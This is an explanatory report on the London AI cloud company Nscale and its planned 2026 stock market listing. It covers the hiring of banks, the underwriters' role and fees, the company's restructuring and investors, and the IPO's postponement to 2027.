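# Nscale's planned stock market listing, from the hiring of banks in February 2026 to its postponement

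## Nscale, AI clouds and what a stock market listing is for

Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. It spent most of 2026 preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares would trade on an exchange. Wang and Vinn (2026) reported on 3 February, in *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say*, that it had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. On 18 September Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed its Form S-1, the registration statement containing the prospectus, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 3 December the press reported that Nscale had postponed the IPO to 2027. Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) gave March as the most likely month.

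Nscale's customers pay for time on GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI models. Nvidia, a shareholder in Nscale, makes most of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out GPUs, among hundreds of other services. A cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips is called a neocloud. Nscale calls itself a "hyperscaler", a word the trade normally keeps for those three companies, but "Neocloud company", the term used in its lobbying registration with the U.S. Senate (2026), is more accurate. Microsoft is both a customer and a competitor of Nscale. Wang and Vinn attribute the growing importance of neoclouds to demand for AI computing that the big clouds cannot meet alone.

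### From the grid connection to the customer's bill

DCD's *Nscale signs 15MW lease agreement with Verne* (2025) describes a lease under which Nscale takes 15 megawatts at a campus in Iceland run by the data centre company Verne, and installs 4,600 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs there through 2026. A megawatt (MW) is a unit of electrical power, enough for 400 to 900 homes; a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The industry measures data centres by power because power usually limits the number of chips before floor space does. Fifteen megawatts across 4,600 GPUs is about 3.3 kilowatts each, which covers the chip, the server around it, the network and the cooling.

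In Iceland, Verne provides the grid connection and the building for Nscale's GPUs, and Nscale pays rent for both. Putting your own machines in somebody else's data centre is called colocation. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, counted five Nscale facilities in operation at the time of the filing, four of them colocation sites. Nscale has its own site at Glomfjord in northern Norway, with 30 MW of hydropower, and it plans to own much more. At Monarch, a campus it is developing in West Virginia, it plans to generate all the electricity on site.

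When Nscale puts up its own buildings, it can use prefabricated modules because it bought the module maker Kontena in 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* reports that a supplier can deliver modules in months, while a fixed building takes 24 to 36 months.

Nscale buys the chips, partly on credit. In February 2026 it announced a $1.4 billion loan to buy GPUs, secured against GPUs (Nscale, 2026). It depends heavily on Nvidia for supply, and its prospectus lists this reliance among the risks to the business (杨, 2026, *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*). According to Deutscher, Nscale had 25,000 GPUs in place in September.

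Nscale also offers software to run on its chips, and customers choose how much of it they want. Some take "bare metal" machines and install all the software themselves, an option that SiliconANGLE (2025) recommends for more demanding users. Others want a cluster that is ready to use. For these customers, Nscale's product description lists Kubernetes, which distributes programs over many machines, and Slurm, which queues large computing jobs. Both are open source, so any competitor can offer them too. Customers who don't want to deal with machines at all can use serverless inference, which lets them send a request to an AI model and get the answer back. In July 2026 Nscale announced that it would expand its software by buying Anyscale, a San Francisco company whose software helps customers get more work out of their GPUs, for $1.65 billion.

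The bill depends on the same choice. Sacra's *Nscale*, a company profile, distinguishes customers who reserve whole clusters from those who pay per token, the word fragments that language models read and write. The large sums come from reservations. Microsoft's 2025 contract for capacity at Narvik, in northern Norway, is worth $6.2 billion over five years, or about $1.2 billion a year on average.

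Wang and Vinn describe a neocloud as a company that owns and operates its data centres, GPUs and software. Nscale owns and operates its GPUs, but its plans to do the same with data centres are mostly unrealised. This matters to a buyer of the shares because a landlord takes a cut of the income at four of the five running sites, and because GPUs lose value much faster than buildings or power connections.

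### Out of a bitcoin miner

Josh Payne, an Australian former coal miner, founded Nscale and runs it. He also founded and ran its predecessor, Arkon Energy, which used renewable electricity to mine bitcoin, according to a 2022 company release. Bitcoin mining means running computers day and night on calculations that the bitcoin network rewards with new coins. Like an AI cloud, it needs cheap power and a building that can get rid of heat. In the same release, Arkon announced that it had raised $28 million and bought Hydrokraft, a Norwegian data centre business. The purchase included the 30 MW hydropower site at Glomfjord, which Arkon thought it could expand to 60 MW, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

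By June 2023 Arkon was moving from mining towards hosting, which means housing other firms' mining machines for a fee. CoinDesk's *Australian Data Center Startup Arkon Expands to U.S* (2023) reported that it had bought a site in Hannibal, Ohio, in the hope of predictable hosting income, and had raised $26 million from Sandton Capital Partners. This was already close to Nscale's business, except that Arkon did not supply the chips. Arkon raised another $110 million in December 2023 and set aside $30 million of it for an AI cloud at the Norwegian site. Built In's *Nscale Secures $155M Series A to Fund Expansion in Europe, North America* dates a first $30 million for Nscale to the same month, and this is almost certainly the same money. Nscale split off from Arkon in early 2024 and announced its name and plans that May.

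Nscale's first large funding round, the Series A of December 2024, raised $155 million and brought its total funding to just over $185 million (Tech.eu, *Nscale raises $155M for AI-ready data centres and GPU infrastructure*, 2024). Nscale (2024) named Sandton as the lead investor, followed by Kestrel 0x1, Blue Sky and Florence Capital. Sandton, Kestrel and, it seems, Blue Sky had all backed Arkon. So a year before it hired banks for a listing, Nscale's funding was largely from investors who had come in through bitcoin.

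That changed with the Series B on 25 September 2025, when Nscale (2025) announced $1.1 billion in a round led by the Norwegian industrial group Aker, with Nvidia, Dell, Nokia and the fund manager Fidelity among the other investors. According to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025), Aker put in $285 million for 9.3% of the company, which implies that Nscale was worth about $3.1 billion. Part of Aker's contribution was land for a data centre, so Nscale probably raised less than $1.1 billion in cash. Nvidia sells Nscale chips, Dell sells it servers and Nokia sells it network equipment, so some of the cash these suppliers invested will return to them as orders. Their money is worth as much to Nscale as any other investor's, but it is weaker evidence of the company's value than the same sum from an investor with nothing to sell.

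Six days later Nscale (2025) reported a further $433 million, again from Nvidia, Dell, Nokia and others. This was a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", in which investors pay at once and receive their shares later, usually at a price that depends on the next funding round. The $2 billion Series C of March 2026 includes this sum, so adding the two together would count it twice.

Nscale's funding rounds up to the end of 2025 total about $1.7 billion. Its revenue for 2025 was $33.0 million, according to the prospectus figure reported in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). According to the Series B announcement, Nscale's leadership team "has built over 50 data centres". The team must have built most of these in earlier jobs, since Nscale itself had five facilities running a year later.

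### Why the money has to come first

A neocloud pays for chips and buildings at the start, while its customers pay rent over several years. This partly explains the gap between funding and revenue, which would be alarming in many businesses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cluster costs $1 billion and a customer pays $300 million a year to use it for five years. Electricity, staff and upkeep take $50 million of that each year. The company is $1 billion down when the customer starts using the cluster. It then gains $250 million a year, recovers its $1 billion by the end of the fourth year and makes its entire profit, $250 million before interest, in the fifth.

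Growth increases the need for outside money. If the same company adds one such cluster at the end of every year, it collects $250 million in the first year and spends another $1 billion. In the second year it collects $500 million and spends $1 billion again. Its cumulative shortfall reaches $2.5 billion after three years and stops growing in the fourth, when revenue from four clusters covers the cost of the next one. Every cluster makes money, but the company still has to find $2.5 billion elsewhere. If each cluster is larger than the one before, as Nscale's are meant to be, it has to find more, and for longer.

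Real projects are slower than this, since a fixed building takes two or three years to bring in its first rent. Before the filing, when Nscale's contracts stood at about $51 billion, The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* pointed out that almost none of that money had come in yet.

Loans can cover much of the funding gap. A lender who sees a signed contract with Microsoft knows roughly how much money will come in and when. But lenders seldom fund a whole project, because they want the owners to put in money too, and to lose it first if construction is late or the customer leaves. The owners' money is called equity, and a company raises it by selling shares, either to a few investors in private rounds or to the public.

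### What a listing brings, and its price

The most obvious benefit of an IPO is new equity. The company sells new shares and keeps the proceeds. It pays no interest on this money and never has to repay it, so a six-month delay in rent that could put a heavily indebted builder in default does less harm to one with more equity. Deutscher cites a Bloomberg report that Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion. Rijo reports that the prospectus assigns the proceeds to "general corporate purposes", including data centre projects. Three billion dollars is more than Nscale had raised from investors by the end of 2025, but at most a tenth of the $30 billion or more that, by Eastmoney's account, it must find to build a campus for its largest customer, the AI company Anthropic. The IPO could not have paid for that campus, but it could have supplied some of the equity to support the loans.

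A listing also gives existing owners a market for their shares. Aker, Sandton and a trust connected with Payne each hold more than 5% of Nscale, according to 杨. While the company is private, an owner who wants to sell has to find a buyer and agree on a price, and often needs the company's consent. On an exchange, the shares have a price every trading day. Owners may also sell some of their shares in the IPO itself. The money from those shares goes to them rather than to Nscale, so it matters whose shares a prospectus offers. Nscale expects nearly all its holders to promise not to sell for 180 days after the IPO, Rijo writes, a standard arrangement that limits how many shares can be sold in the first months.

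Listed shares are also useful as payment. Nscale often buys companies: Kontena in 2024, then Anyscale and the owner of the Monarch site in 2026. Someone who sells a business for private shares has to rely on an estimate of their value, whereas listed shares have a public price and can be sold after any agreed waiting period. The same applies to employees paid partly in shares.

A listing generally makes borrowing easier, because lenders like the extra equity and the regular accounts, and a listed company can sell bonds to more buyers. This benefit matters less for Nscale. On 31 August 2026, while still private, it closed loans of about $3 billion for two American sites, both with investment-grade ratings, which agencies give to safer debt (Nscale, 2026). It evidently did not need a listing to borrow for those projects. A listing would help more with debt backed by the company as a whole.

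In return, the company must publish a prospectus with audited accounts, large contracts and the risks to the business. After the IPO, it must also report regularly and announce important events promptly. Competitors, suppliers and customers read all of this. Nscale's September filing disclosed to anyone negotiating with it that it lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 and had no committed financing for its agreements with Anthropic, worth up to $44.6 billion. A private company can keep such facts to itself and its lenders. Access to this information is the best reason for share buyers to welcome a listing.

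The other drawback of a listing is exposure to the market. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, listed in March 2025 at a value of about $23 billion, and Wang and Vinn put it at $46 billion to $48 billion by early 2026. Its shareholders gained, but CoreWeave had sold its new shares for roughly half of what they would have fetched a year later. A fall in the share price does more harm, because acquisitions then require more shares, employees' share-based pay loses value, and each new issue dilutes the existing owners more. Market conditions also determine whether a company can list at a price its owners will accept. It can wait for better conditions, as Nscale is now doing, but it must still pay on time for the chips and buildings needed for contracts it has already signed.

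## Hiring the banks and what banks do in a listing

On 3 February 2026, Wang and Vinn reported that Nscale had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. They cited "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private and said Nscale had not yet set a timetable. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Nscale all declined to comment. The article gave no exchange or amount, and the only listing date it mentioned came from an October 2025 Financial Times report that Nscale planned to list in the second half of 2026.

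The sources were right about both banks. The Form S-1 of 18 September lists them and Morgan Stanley as lead bookrunners, the banks in charge of collecting orders for the shares. The work was also further along in February than the lack of a timetable suggests. Rijo found in the SEC's records that Nscale submitted a first confidential draft of its registration statement on 17 February, two weeks after the article. Such a draft needs accounts and a long description of the business, which usually take months to prepare, so the bankers and lawyers had almost certainly started well before the news came out.

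### What the underwriters do

An underwriter is a bank that prepares a share offering, finds buyers and usually buys the shares itself for resale. The *London Capital Markets Execution Handbook* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, sets out the stages of an IPO. It covers London practice, but the main stages are much the same in New York.

The banks begin with due diligence, which means checking what the company says about itself. They and their lawyers read contracts, question managers, visit sites and call customers. Nscale states that it has $103.4 billion of customer commitments, so they would need to check the conditions under which Microsoft and Anthropic can leave their agreements, and compare the promised delivery dates with the construction schedules. The banks also negotiate what Cleary Gottlieb calls a "comfort package". Its main part is a letter in which the company's auditor,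 here KPMG, confirms that it has compared figures in the prospectus with the company's accounts.

US law gives the banks a good reason to do this properly. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue the underwriters as well as the company if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission. The company has almost no defence, but an underwriter can avoid liability by showing that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the document said. For audited accounts, it only has to show that it had no reason to doubt them. Each bank's liability is normally limited to the total price of the shares it underwrote. Companies also promise in indemnity letters to cover the banks' losses, but the SEC considers such promises unenforceable for breaches of this Act.

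At the same time, the company's lawyers, Latham & Watkins in Nscale's case, usually draft the prospectus, and the banks and their lawyers go through it line by line. The prospectus has to both sell the shares and protect everyone involved from lawsuits, so it combines an ambitious description of the business with dozens of pages of risks. SEC staff then send comments and the company revises the draft. Nscale submitted amended drafts in May, June and August before it filed publicly.

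Meanwhile the banks sound out investors. US rules let them and the company meet large institutions privately, even before the public filing, to ask what they think of the business. Investors don't place orders at these meetings, but the banks learn which of the company's arguments investors accept and roughly what they might pay. Formal selling starts with the roadshow, one or two weeks of investor meetings that normally begin once the company has published a price range. Nscale had not reached that stage by mid-November. Its amended filing still left the price range and the number of shares blank, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026).

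During the roadshow the banks build the order book, a list of who wants how many shares at what price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company offers 100 million shares at $27 to $33. The banks collect orders for 300 million shares at $27, but some funds drop out at higher prices, leaving orders for 180 million at $30 and 90 million at $33. The offering would fail at $33 because there are too few orders to sell all the shares. At $30 there are orders for 1.8 times the shares on offer, but real demand may be lower, because funds often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it. The banks would probably advise a price near $30, but the company's board decides.

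The company and the banks sign the underwriting agreement only at that point. In the usual US form, a "firm commitment", the banks buy all the shares at a discount and resell them at the IPO price to buyers they have already lined up. They carry the risk for a few days at most. The banks named in Nscale's September prospectus had therefore not yet promised to buy any shares.

The lead banks also decide, in consultation with the company, how many shares each investor gets. With orders for 180 million shares and only 100 million to give out, they can favour funds that are likely to hold for years over funds that will sell on the first morning. They could also favour funds that pay them well for other services. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, forbids banks to allocate IPO shares in return for inflated commissions, or to executives whose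 companies they hope to win as clients.

The banks' last job is to support the price once trading starts. In the example, they sell 115 million shares at $30 instead of 100 million, borrowing the extra 15 million from an existing owner. If the price drops to $27, they buy 15 million shares on the exchange and return them to the lender. Their buying slows the fall, and they earn $3 a share on it. If the price rises to $35, buying on the exchange would lose them money, so they use an option to buy 15 million shares from the company at the IPO price, less their fee. This option, known as a greenshoe, normally covers up to 15% of the offering and lasts 30 days, so investors should not expect price support after the first month.

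### What the banks charge

Nscale has left the underwriting fee blank in its prospectus, so the fee has to be estimated from other IPOs. It is the discount at which the banks buy the shares, stated as a percentage of the money raised. The rate varies little among small and mid-sized American IPOs. Chen and Ritter, in *The Seven Percent Solution* (2000), found that more than 90% of IPOs raising between $20 million and $80 million in the late 1990s paid exactly 7%.

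Large companies pay a much lower rate. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, paid its underwriters 2.5% of the $3.4 billion it raised in 2017, and the ride-hailing company Lyft paid 2.75% on $2.3 billion in 2019, according to their prospectuses. On a $3 billion IPO, Nscale would pay $75 million at Snap's rate or $82.5 million at Lyft's, plus legal, audit and listing costs. If the banks also used a full 15% greenshoe option to buy new shares, Nscale would sell another $450 million of stock and pay $11.25 million more at Snap's rate.

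By an old convention, about a fifth of the fee pays for managing the deal, a fifth for underwriting risk and expenses, and three fifths for selling. If the fee is $75 million, that is about $15 million each for management and underwriting and $45 million for selling. The lead banks collect most of the fee because they manage the deal and usually get credit for most of the sales.

The share price matters more to the owners than the banks' fee. If a company sells $3 billion of shares on the banks' advice at a price 10% below what investors would have paid, it gives up about $330 million, more than four times the fee in this example. Negotiating the fee down from 2.5% to 2% would save $15 million. A company choosing banks should therefore care mainly about how well they judge demand and whether they have an incentive to misjudge it.

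### Banks that already knew the company

Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were already working for Nscale when they took on the IPO. On 8 January, Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Is Said to Eye $2 Billion Funding Round* (2026) reported that they were helping Nscale raise about $2 billion privately. That round became the Series C, and Nscale named the two banks as joint placement agents when it announced the round in March. A placement agent finds investors for a private sale of shares for a fee but, unlike an underwriter, does not buy the shares.

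In early September, The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Goldman was also working on an Nscale fundraising of up to $3.5 billion, partly in convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Goldman thus worked on three large Nscale financings within a year, and JPMorgan on at least two.

Hiring the banks that handled a company's last private round has practical advantages. Due diligence on a company with sites in several countries and contracts worth tens of billions takes a long time, and a bank that has just done much of it can build on that work. A bank that spent the winter offering the shares to funds also knows which ones hesitated and why. By March, Goldman and JPMorgan also had some reputation at stake, because investors who had bought Series C shares through them would be among those who lost money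 if the IPO went badly.

The case against rests on how the banks are paid. In the $3 billion example, a bank group that advises cutting the price by 10% gives up $7.5 million in fees. If it advises the company not to list, it gives up the whole $75 million. Underwriters normally get their fee only when the deal closes, so they have a much stronger interest in completing the IPO than in getting the highest price. Nscale will also need tens of billions of dollars in further financing, and a bank that raises awkward questions about the Anthropic contract in the autumn may not be hired to arrange the next loan in the spring. A bank that worked on earlier deals also has some reason to avoid finding problems it missed in them.

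Research on such relationships is mixed. Before 1933, American commercial banks could both lend to companies and underwrite their securities, and critics accused them of passing bad loans on to the public. Kroszner and Rajan's *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994) found that the securities these banks underwrote defaulted less often than comparable ones from independent investment banks. But Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), which studied IPOs of the early 1990s, found that shares recommended by the underwriters' own analysts did worse than shares recommended by analysts at other firms. The two results are compatible, since a bank may choose its clients carefully and still praise them too highly afterwards. For a buyer of Nscale's shares, the involvement of Goldman and JPMorgan is modest evidence that the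 company's documents are sound, but the banks' opinion of the share price deserves some skepticism.

Fees from a company's earlier fundraisings do not give a bank a conflict of interest under FINRA's Rule 5121, the US rule on underwriters' conflicts. An underwriter does have a conflict if, for example, it controls the company, which includes owning 10% or more of its common equity. It also has one if at least 5% of the net proceeds will go to the bank or its affiliates, typically to repay a loan. On a $3 billion IPO, that threshold would be about $146 million. A bank with a conflict must disclose it prominently, and in some cases an independent underwriter must help prepare the prospectus. Nscale has described its planned use of the proceeds too broadly to show whether any underwriter would have a loan repaid. The underwriting section of the final prospectus, where companies list their other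 dealings with the banks, should show this.

Milbank represents the banks in the IPO, according to Rijo, and underwriters' counsel typically does much of the due diligence. In September 2025 Milbank (2025) announced that it had also worked with Nscale on its Series B, and one of its partners was "thrilled to support Nscale on its incredible growth trajectory". Lawyers may generally change sides if the clients consent. Milbank's familiarity with Nscale saves time, but the firm now has to look for faults in a company whose growth it praised a year before.

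### From two banks to twenty-two

In August the press still linked only Goldman and JPMorgan to the IPO. The Next Web named them as advisers on 7 August, and SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026) did the same two weeks later. Morgan Stanley appeared as the third lead bank in the public filing of 18 September. It may have joined late, or it may have been working on the IPO for months without anyone telling reporters. Nscale had not named it as a placement agent for the Series C, so it probably has a somewhat fresher view of the company than the other two, though its fee also depends on the IPO going ahead.

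Reports disagree about how many underwriters there are in total, but 22 is better supported than 23. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026) gives 23 without a breakdown. Rijo's reading of the S-1 lists three lead bookrunners, ten other bookrunners (including RBC Capital Markets, BofA Securities, Mizuho and Cantor) and nine co-managers, which makes 22. 杨 also counts 22, with three leads and 19 other banks.

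The titles reflect how much work each bank does. The leads run the order book, advise on price and decide how many shares each investor gets. The other bookrunners bring in orders from their own clients, and co-managers usually sell a small part of the shares and may later assign an analyst to cover the company. If the three leads took 70% of a $75 million fee, an invented but plausible split, each would get $17.5 million. The other 19 banks would share the remaining $22.5 million, or about $1.2 million each.

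Nscale's 13 bookrunners were not out of proportion to the amount it wanted to raise. Csquare, an American operator of 64 data centres, had ten joint bookrunners for its IPO in the summer of 2026, according to Renaissance Capital, a research firm that follows new listings. Csquare planned to raise $1.3 billion, less than half of what Nscale wanted. JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, BofA and RBC worked on both deals.

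One likely reason for the large group is that Nscale needs many banks to help finance its buildings and chips. Companies often reward lenders, or banks they would like as lenders, with a place in the IPO. 24/7 Wall St. wrote that a lead group of this calibre typically signals that the company and its bankers expect substantial demand from institutions. They may well have expected that in September, but joining the group required little of the 19 junior banks and did not commit them to anything.

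### Other ways onto an exchange

A company can also list without an IPO, through a direct listing. It registers its existing shares, and their owners can sell them on the exchange from the first day. Banks may advise, but none buys and resells the shares. QumulusAI, a small American cloud company that runs its machines in its own and other firms' data centres, filed for a direct listing on Nasdaq on 31 December 2025 and listed in July 2026. Renaissance Capital's *Cloud computing service provider QumulusAI files for a direct listing* (2025) states that existing shareholders would sell and the company would raise no new capital. At the midpoint of the prices investors had paid earlier that year, QumulusAI was worth $72 million.

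A direct listing saves the underwriting fee and the discount at which IPO shares usually sell. It suits a company that has enough cash and whose owners want a market for their shares. Nscale is short of cash, so it could not use the ordinary form, in which the company sells no new shares. Since the end of 2020 the New York Stock Exchange has allowed companies to sell new shares in the opening auction of a direct listing, but few have done so. Nscale would have had to raise $3 billion in one morning, without an order book or a bank obliged to buy the shares.

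Buyers also have less protection in a direct listing. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers suing under section 11 must show that their own shares were registered under the registration statement they are challenging. This is nearly impossible when registered and unregistered shares start trading on the same day. It is much easier in an IPO like the one Nscale plans, because existing owners must wait 180 days to sell, so nearly all the shares trading at first come from the offering.

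The other alternative is a merger with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell company with no business. The shell sells shares to the public, usually at $10 each, puts the money in a trust and looks for a private company to merge with. That company's owners get shares in the combined firm, which keeps the shell's listing. The French quantum computing company Pasqal took this route in August 2026.

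A merger with a shell company brings in new money, and the company negotiates its value with one counterparty instead of depending on an order book. But the shell's shareholders can ask for their $10 a share back once they see the target. If a shell holds $300 million and owners of 90% of the shares do this, the company gets $30 million. It still has to accept the dilution from the shell's founders, who typically hold a fifth of the shell's shares and paid almost nothing for them. To make up the shortfall, companies arrange a private share sale alongside the merger, which requires much the same work from banks as a private round.

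The shell's size would have been the main problem for Nscale. Very few shells have ever held $3 billion. One that did, Pershing Square Tontine, raised $4 billion in 2020, failed to complete a merger and returned the money in 2022. Without a suitable shell, Nscale would have had to raise most of the money from private investors, and the Series C had shown that it could do that without a shell. An IPO was the sensible choice for a company that wanted both several billion dollars of new equity and a market for its shares.

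### How far hired banks predict a listing

A company that hires banks has decided to prepare for a listing, which involves some legal and audit fees and a good deal of its managers' time. It can still stop at any point before pricing. The best data on how often companies stop cover a later stage, after the public filing. *Second Time Lucky?* (Dunbar and Foerster, 2008), a study of American IPO filings from 1985 to 2000, found that roughly a fifth of the companies that filed later withdrew. Only about 9% of those that withdrew came back and completed an IPO, or perhaps two of every 100 companies that filed.

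A company that has only hired banks must be somewhat less likely to list than one that has filed publicly, because some companies give up before that stage. Nobody knows how much less likely, because companies have been able to submit drafts confidentially since 2012, as Nscale did, and those that abandon a confidential draft usually leave no public trace. The February report was therefore reason to think a listing more likely than not, but it didn't help predict the date.

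Postponements are harder to count than withdrawals, since a company can leave its filing inactive for months without announcing anything. A long gap between the public filing and the price range can suggest a postponement. Csquare set its range on 6 July, less than three weeks after filing publicly on 16 June, according to Renaissance Capital's *Data center operator Csquare sets terms for $1.3 billion IPO* (2026). Nscale had still not set a range eight weeks after its public filing, when it amended the filing in November.

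The August reports included warnings that now look well judged. The Next Web said the timing could slip, and PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars* noted that deliberations were still going on. On 10 November, The Telegraph reported that executives were considering a pause until 2027. Reuters repeated this in *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. The news of 3 December supported The Telegraph's report.

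American IPOs had raised a record $146 billion by 8 September, or $71 billion without the rocket company SpaceX, according to Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026). The firm's index of newly listed companies was up 15% for the year, although well below its summer peak. A general shortage of buyers in the autumn therefore does not obviously explain the postponement.

Nscale has postponed its IPO, which is a milder step than withdrawing the filing, so Dunbar and Foerster's finding that about 9% of firms that withdraw an IPO later complete one does not apply to it. Eastmoney reports that the date may still change and could even be moved earlier. Goldman, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley normally won't receive their underwriting fee until the shares are sold.

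## Preparing the company and choosing New York

When Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan began work on the listing, Nscale was a private limited company, which English law bars from selling shares to the public. It must first become a public limited company, or plc. This requires a three-quarters majority of shareholders' votes, at least £50,000 of share capital and an auditor's statement, based on a recent balance sheet, that the company's net assets cover its capital. Nscale plans to convert shortly before the offering closes. Most of the preparation came earlier, when it had to bring its businesses under one parent company, settle what its partners were owed and find directors whom outside investors would trust.

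### A new parent company

Nscale is listing a new company instead of its old parent. CorpSignals' *Nscale Limited* dates the new company's registration to 22 December 2025, six weeks before the press learned about the banks. The company was originally called DSNS Holdings Limited. Rijo reports that on 4 and 5 May 2026 it became the parent of Nscale Global Holdings, the old parent, and Arkon Energy, the bitcoin business from which Nscale had split off two years earlier. In a reorganisation like this, owners normally swap their old shares for shares in the new parent, and no cash changes hands.

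Bringing Arkon into the group partly reverses the 2024 split. Payne founded both companies, so if Arkon had stayed outside, buyers of Nscale's shares would have had to check whether dealings between the two favoured him. Buyers now own part of both companies, but also take on any debts and disputes Arkon still has.

At the same time, Nscale split each of its shares into 60. A split lowers the price of each share without changing the company's value. For example, a company with 10 million shares worth $1,800 each would have 600 million shares worth $30 each after a 60-for-1 split. American companies usually price their IPO shares in the tens of dollars, which also makes it easier to give employees small grants of shares.

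### Settling with Aker

In October 2025 the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced that it had completed a joint venture with Nscale at Narvik, and that it could convert its 50% stake in the venture into Nscale shares at a future IPO (Aker, 2025). This would have bothered IPO buyers, who would have had to work out how many new shares Aker was going to get.

The Series C funding round removed this problem. Aker (2026) announced on 9 March that it would invest $350 million in cash, give Nscale its half of the joint venture and receive in full a previously agreed further payment (an earn-out). Its stake would rise from 9.3% to 27.3% of the issued shares, or 23.9% fully diluted (counting shares that holders of options and similar rights may still receive). At the round's valuation of $14.6 billion, $350 million buys about 2.4% of the company. The joint venture and the earn-out therefore account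 for at least 12 percentage points of the increase, worth about $1.8 billion.

In return, Nscale keeps all the profit from Narvik, where customers had signed up for all of the initial 230 MW, according to Aker's first-quarter report. It is hard to tell whether $1.8 billion was a fair price. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, is also vice chair of Nscale's board, so Aker had influence on both sides of the deal. A careful buyer would check the deal in the prospectus's section on related-party transactions.

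The same goes for the purchase of American Intelligence & Power Corporation, the owner of the Monarch site, which Nscale (2026) announced on 16 March. When Aker (2026) completed its own deal on 27 March, it expected this purchase to reduce its stake from 23.9% to 22.7%. That implies Nscale was paying with new shares equal to about 5% of the company, worth nearly $800 million at the Series C price. One of the seller's two sponsors was the investment firm 8090 Industries, which had also led the Series C with Aker in March.

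### Buying Anyscale

In July, Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale for a reported $1.65 billion, 50 times Nscale's 2025 revenue and more than half of what it hoped to raise in the IPO. Anyscale sells a managed version of Ray, an open-source program that its founders created at the University of California, Berkeley, to spread AI work over many machines. Investors had valued Anyscale at $1 billion in 2021.

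The case for buying Anyscale is that customers who rent bare machines compare prices and leave easily. Software they have built their work around gives them a reason to stay, and Nscale can charge extra for it. But Ray is free, so other clouds can offer it too. Some of them also sell Anyscale's service and may lose interest once a competitor owns it. And Nscale's contracted revenue comes mostly from Microsoft and Anthropic, which have plenty of software engineers of their own. The purchase makes most sense as an attempt to win smaller customers, of which Nscale has few so far.

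The Anyscale purchase may also add accounts to the filing. US rules require separate audited accounts for a large acquisition. If the buyer has no listed shares, one test of size compares the price with the buyer's total assets at the last year-end. If Nscale had less than $3.3 billion of assets, the price exceeds 50% of them, and the prospectus must include Anyscale's accounts even before the purchase closes. If the price is between 20% and 50% of assets, the accounts aren't required until about 75 days after closing. Investors in a March 2027 listing could therefore see accounts that an autumn prospectus might have left out, depending on when the purchase closes.

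### The directors

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires a newly listed company to have a majority of independent directors within a year, and an audit committee made up only of independent directors. Private companies often fill their boards with managers and investors. Nscale's directors in late 2025 included Rael Nurick, a founder of Sandton, according to Companies House, the British company register.

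The register also shows that three directors left on 25 February 2026, eight days after Nscale submitted its draft prospectus. On 9 March Nscale announced that three new directors would join: Sheryl Sandberg, a former chief operating officer of Meta; Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who also worked at Meta; and Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo. Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart before moving to OpenAI, joined later. The Next Web wrote that the board "reads like a listing prospectus".

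These directors know how large listed companies work, and Sandberg and Clegg can get a meeting with almost anyone. Decker is probably the most useful of them to investors because she was also Yahoo's finance chief, and overseeing the accounts will be a large part of the board's job. None of the four made their name in construction or electricity, where Nscale's main risks lie. Eriksen knows heavy industry well, but audit committee rules will probably exclude him because he is an executive of such a large shareholder.

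### Who controls Nscale

Every ordinary share will carry one vote after the IPO, except for a class of non-voting shares that only Nvidia will hold. At many technology companies, the founders keep shares with extra votes. CoreWeave's class B shares, for example, carry ten votes each.

Aker is the largest of the shareholders with more than 5%, ahead of Sandton and the trust linked to Payne. Payne seems to have had much more power earlier. A January 2026 Companies House filing lists Payne as a "person with significant control" of the old parent, which usually means holding more than 25% of the shares or votes.

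That threshold matters because English companies need 75% of the votes cast to change their constitution, or to waive existing shareholders' right of first refusal on new shares sold for cash. A holder with more than 25% can block both alone. Aker expected to have 25.8% of the issued shares after the Monarch purchase. CorpSignals reports that no shareholder of Nscale Limited has as much as 25%, but Aker's own figure is the better one for the spring, because CorpSignals warns that its data may be inaccurate and its source may predate the May reorganisation.

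An IPO would take Aker below the threshold but might not end its veto, because shareholders seldom all vote. If Nscale sold $3 billion of new shares and was worth $35 billion afterwards, Aker's stake would fall from 25.8% to about 23.6%. With a turnout of 80%, Aker would still have 29.5% of the votes cast. Converting Nscale's loan notes into shares would reduce that share somewhat.

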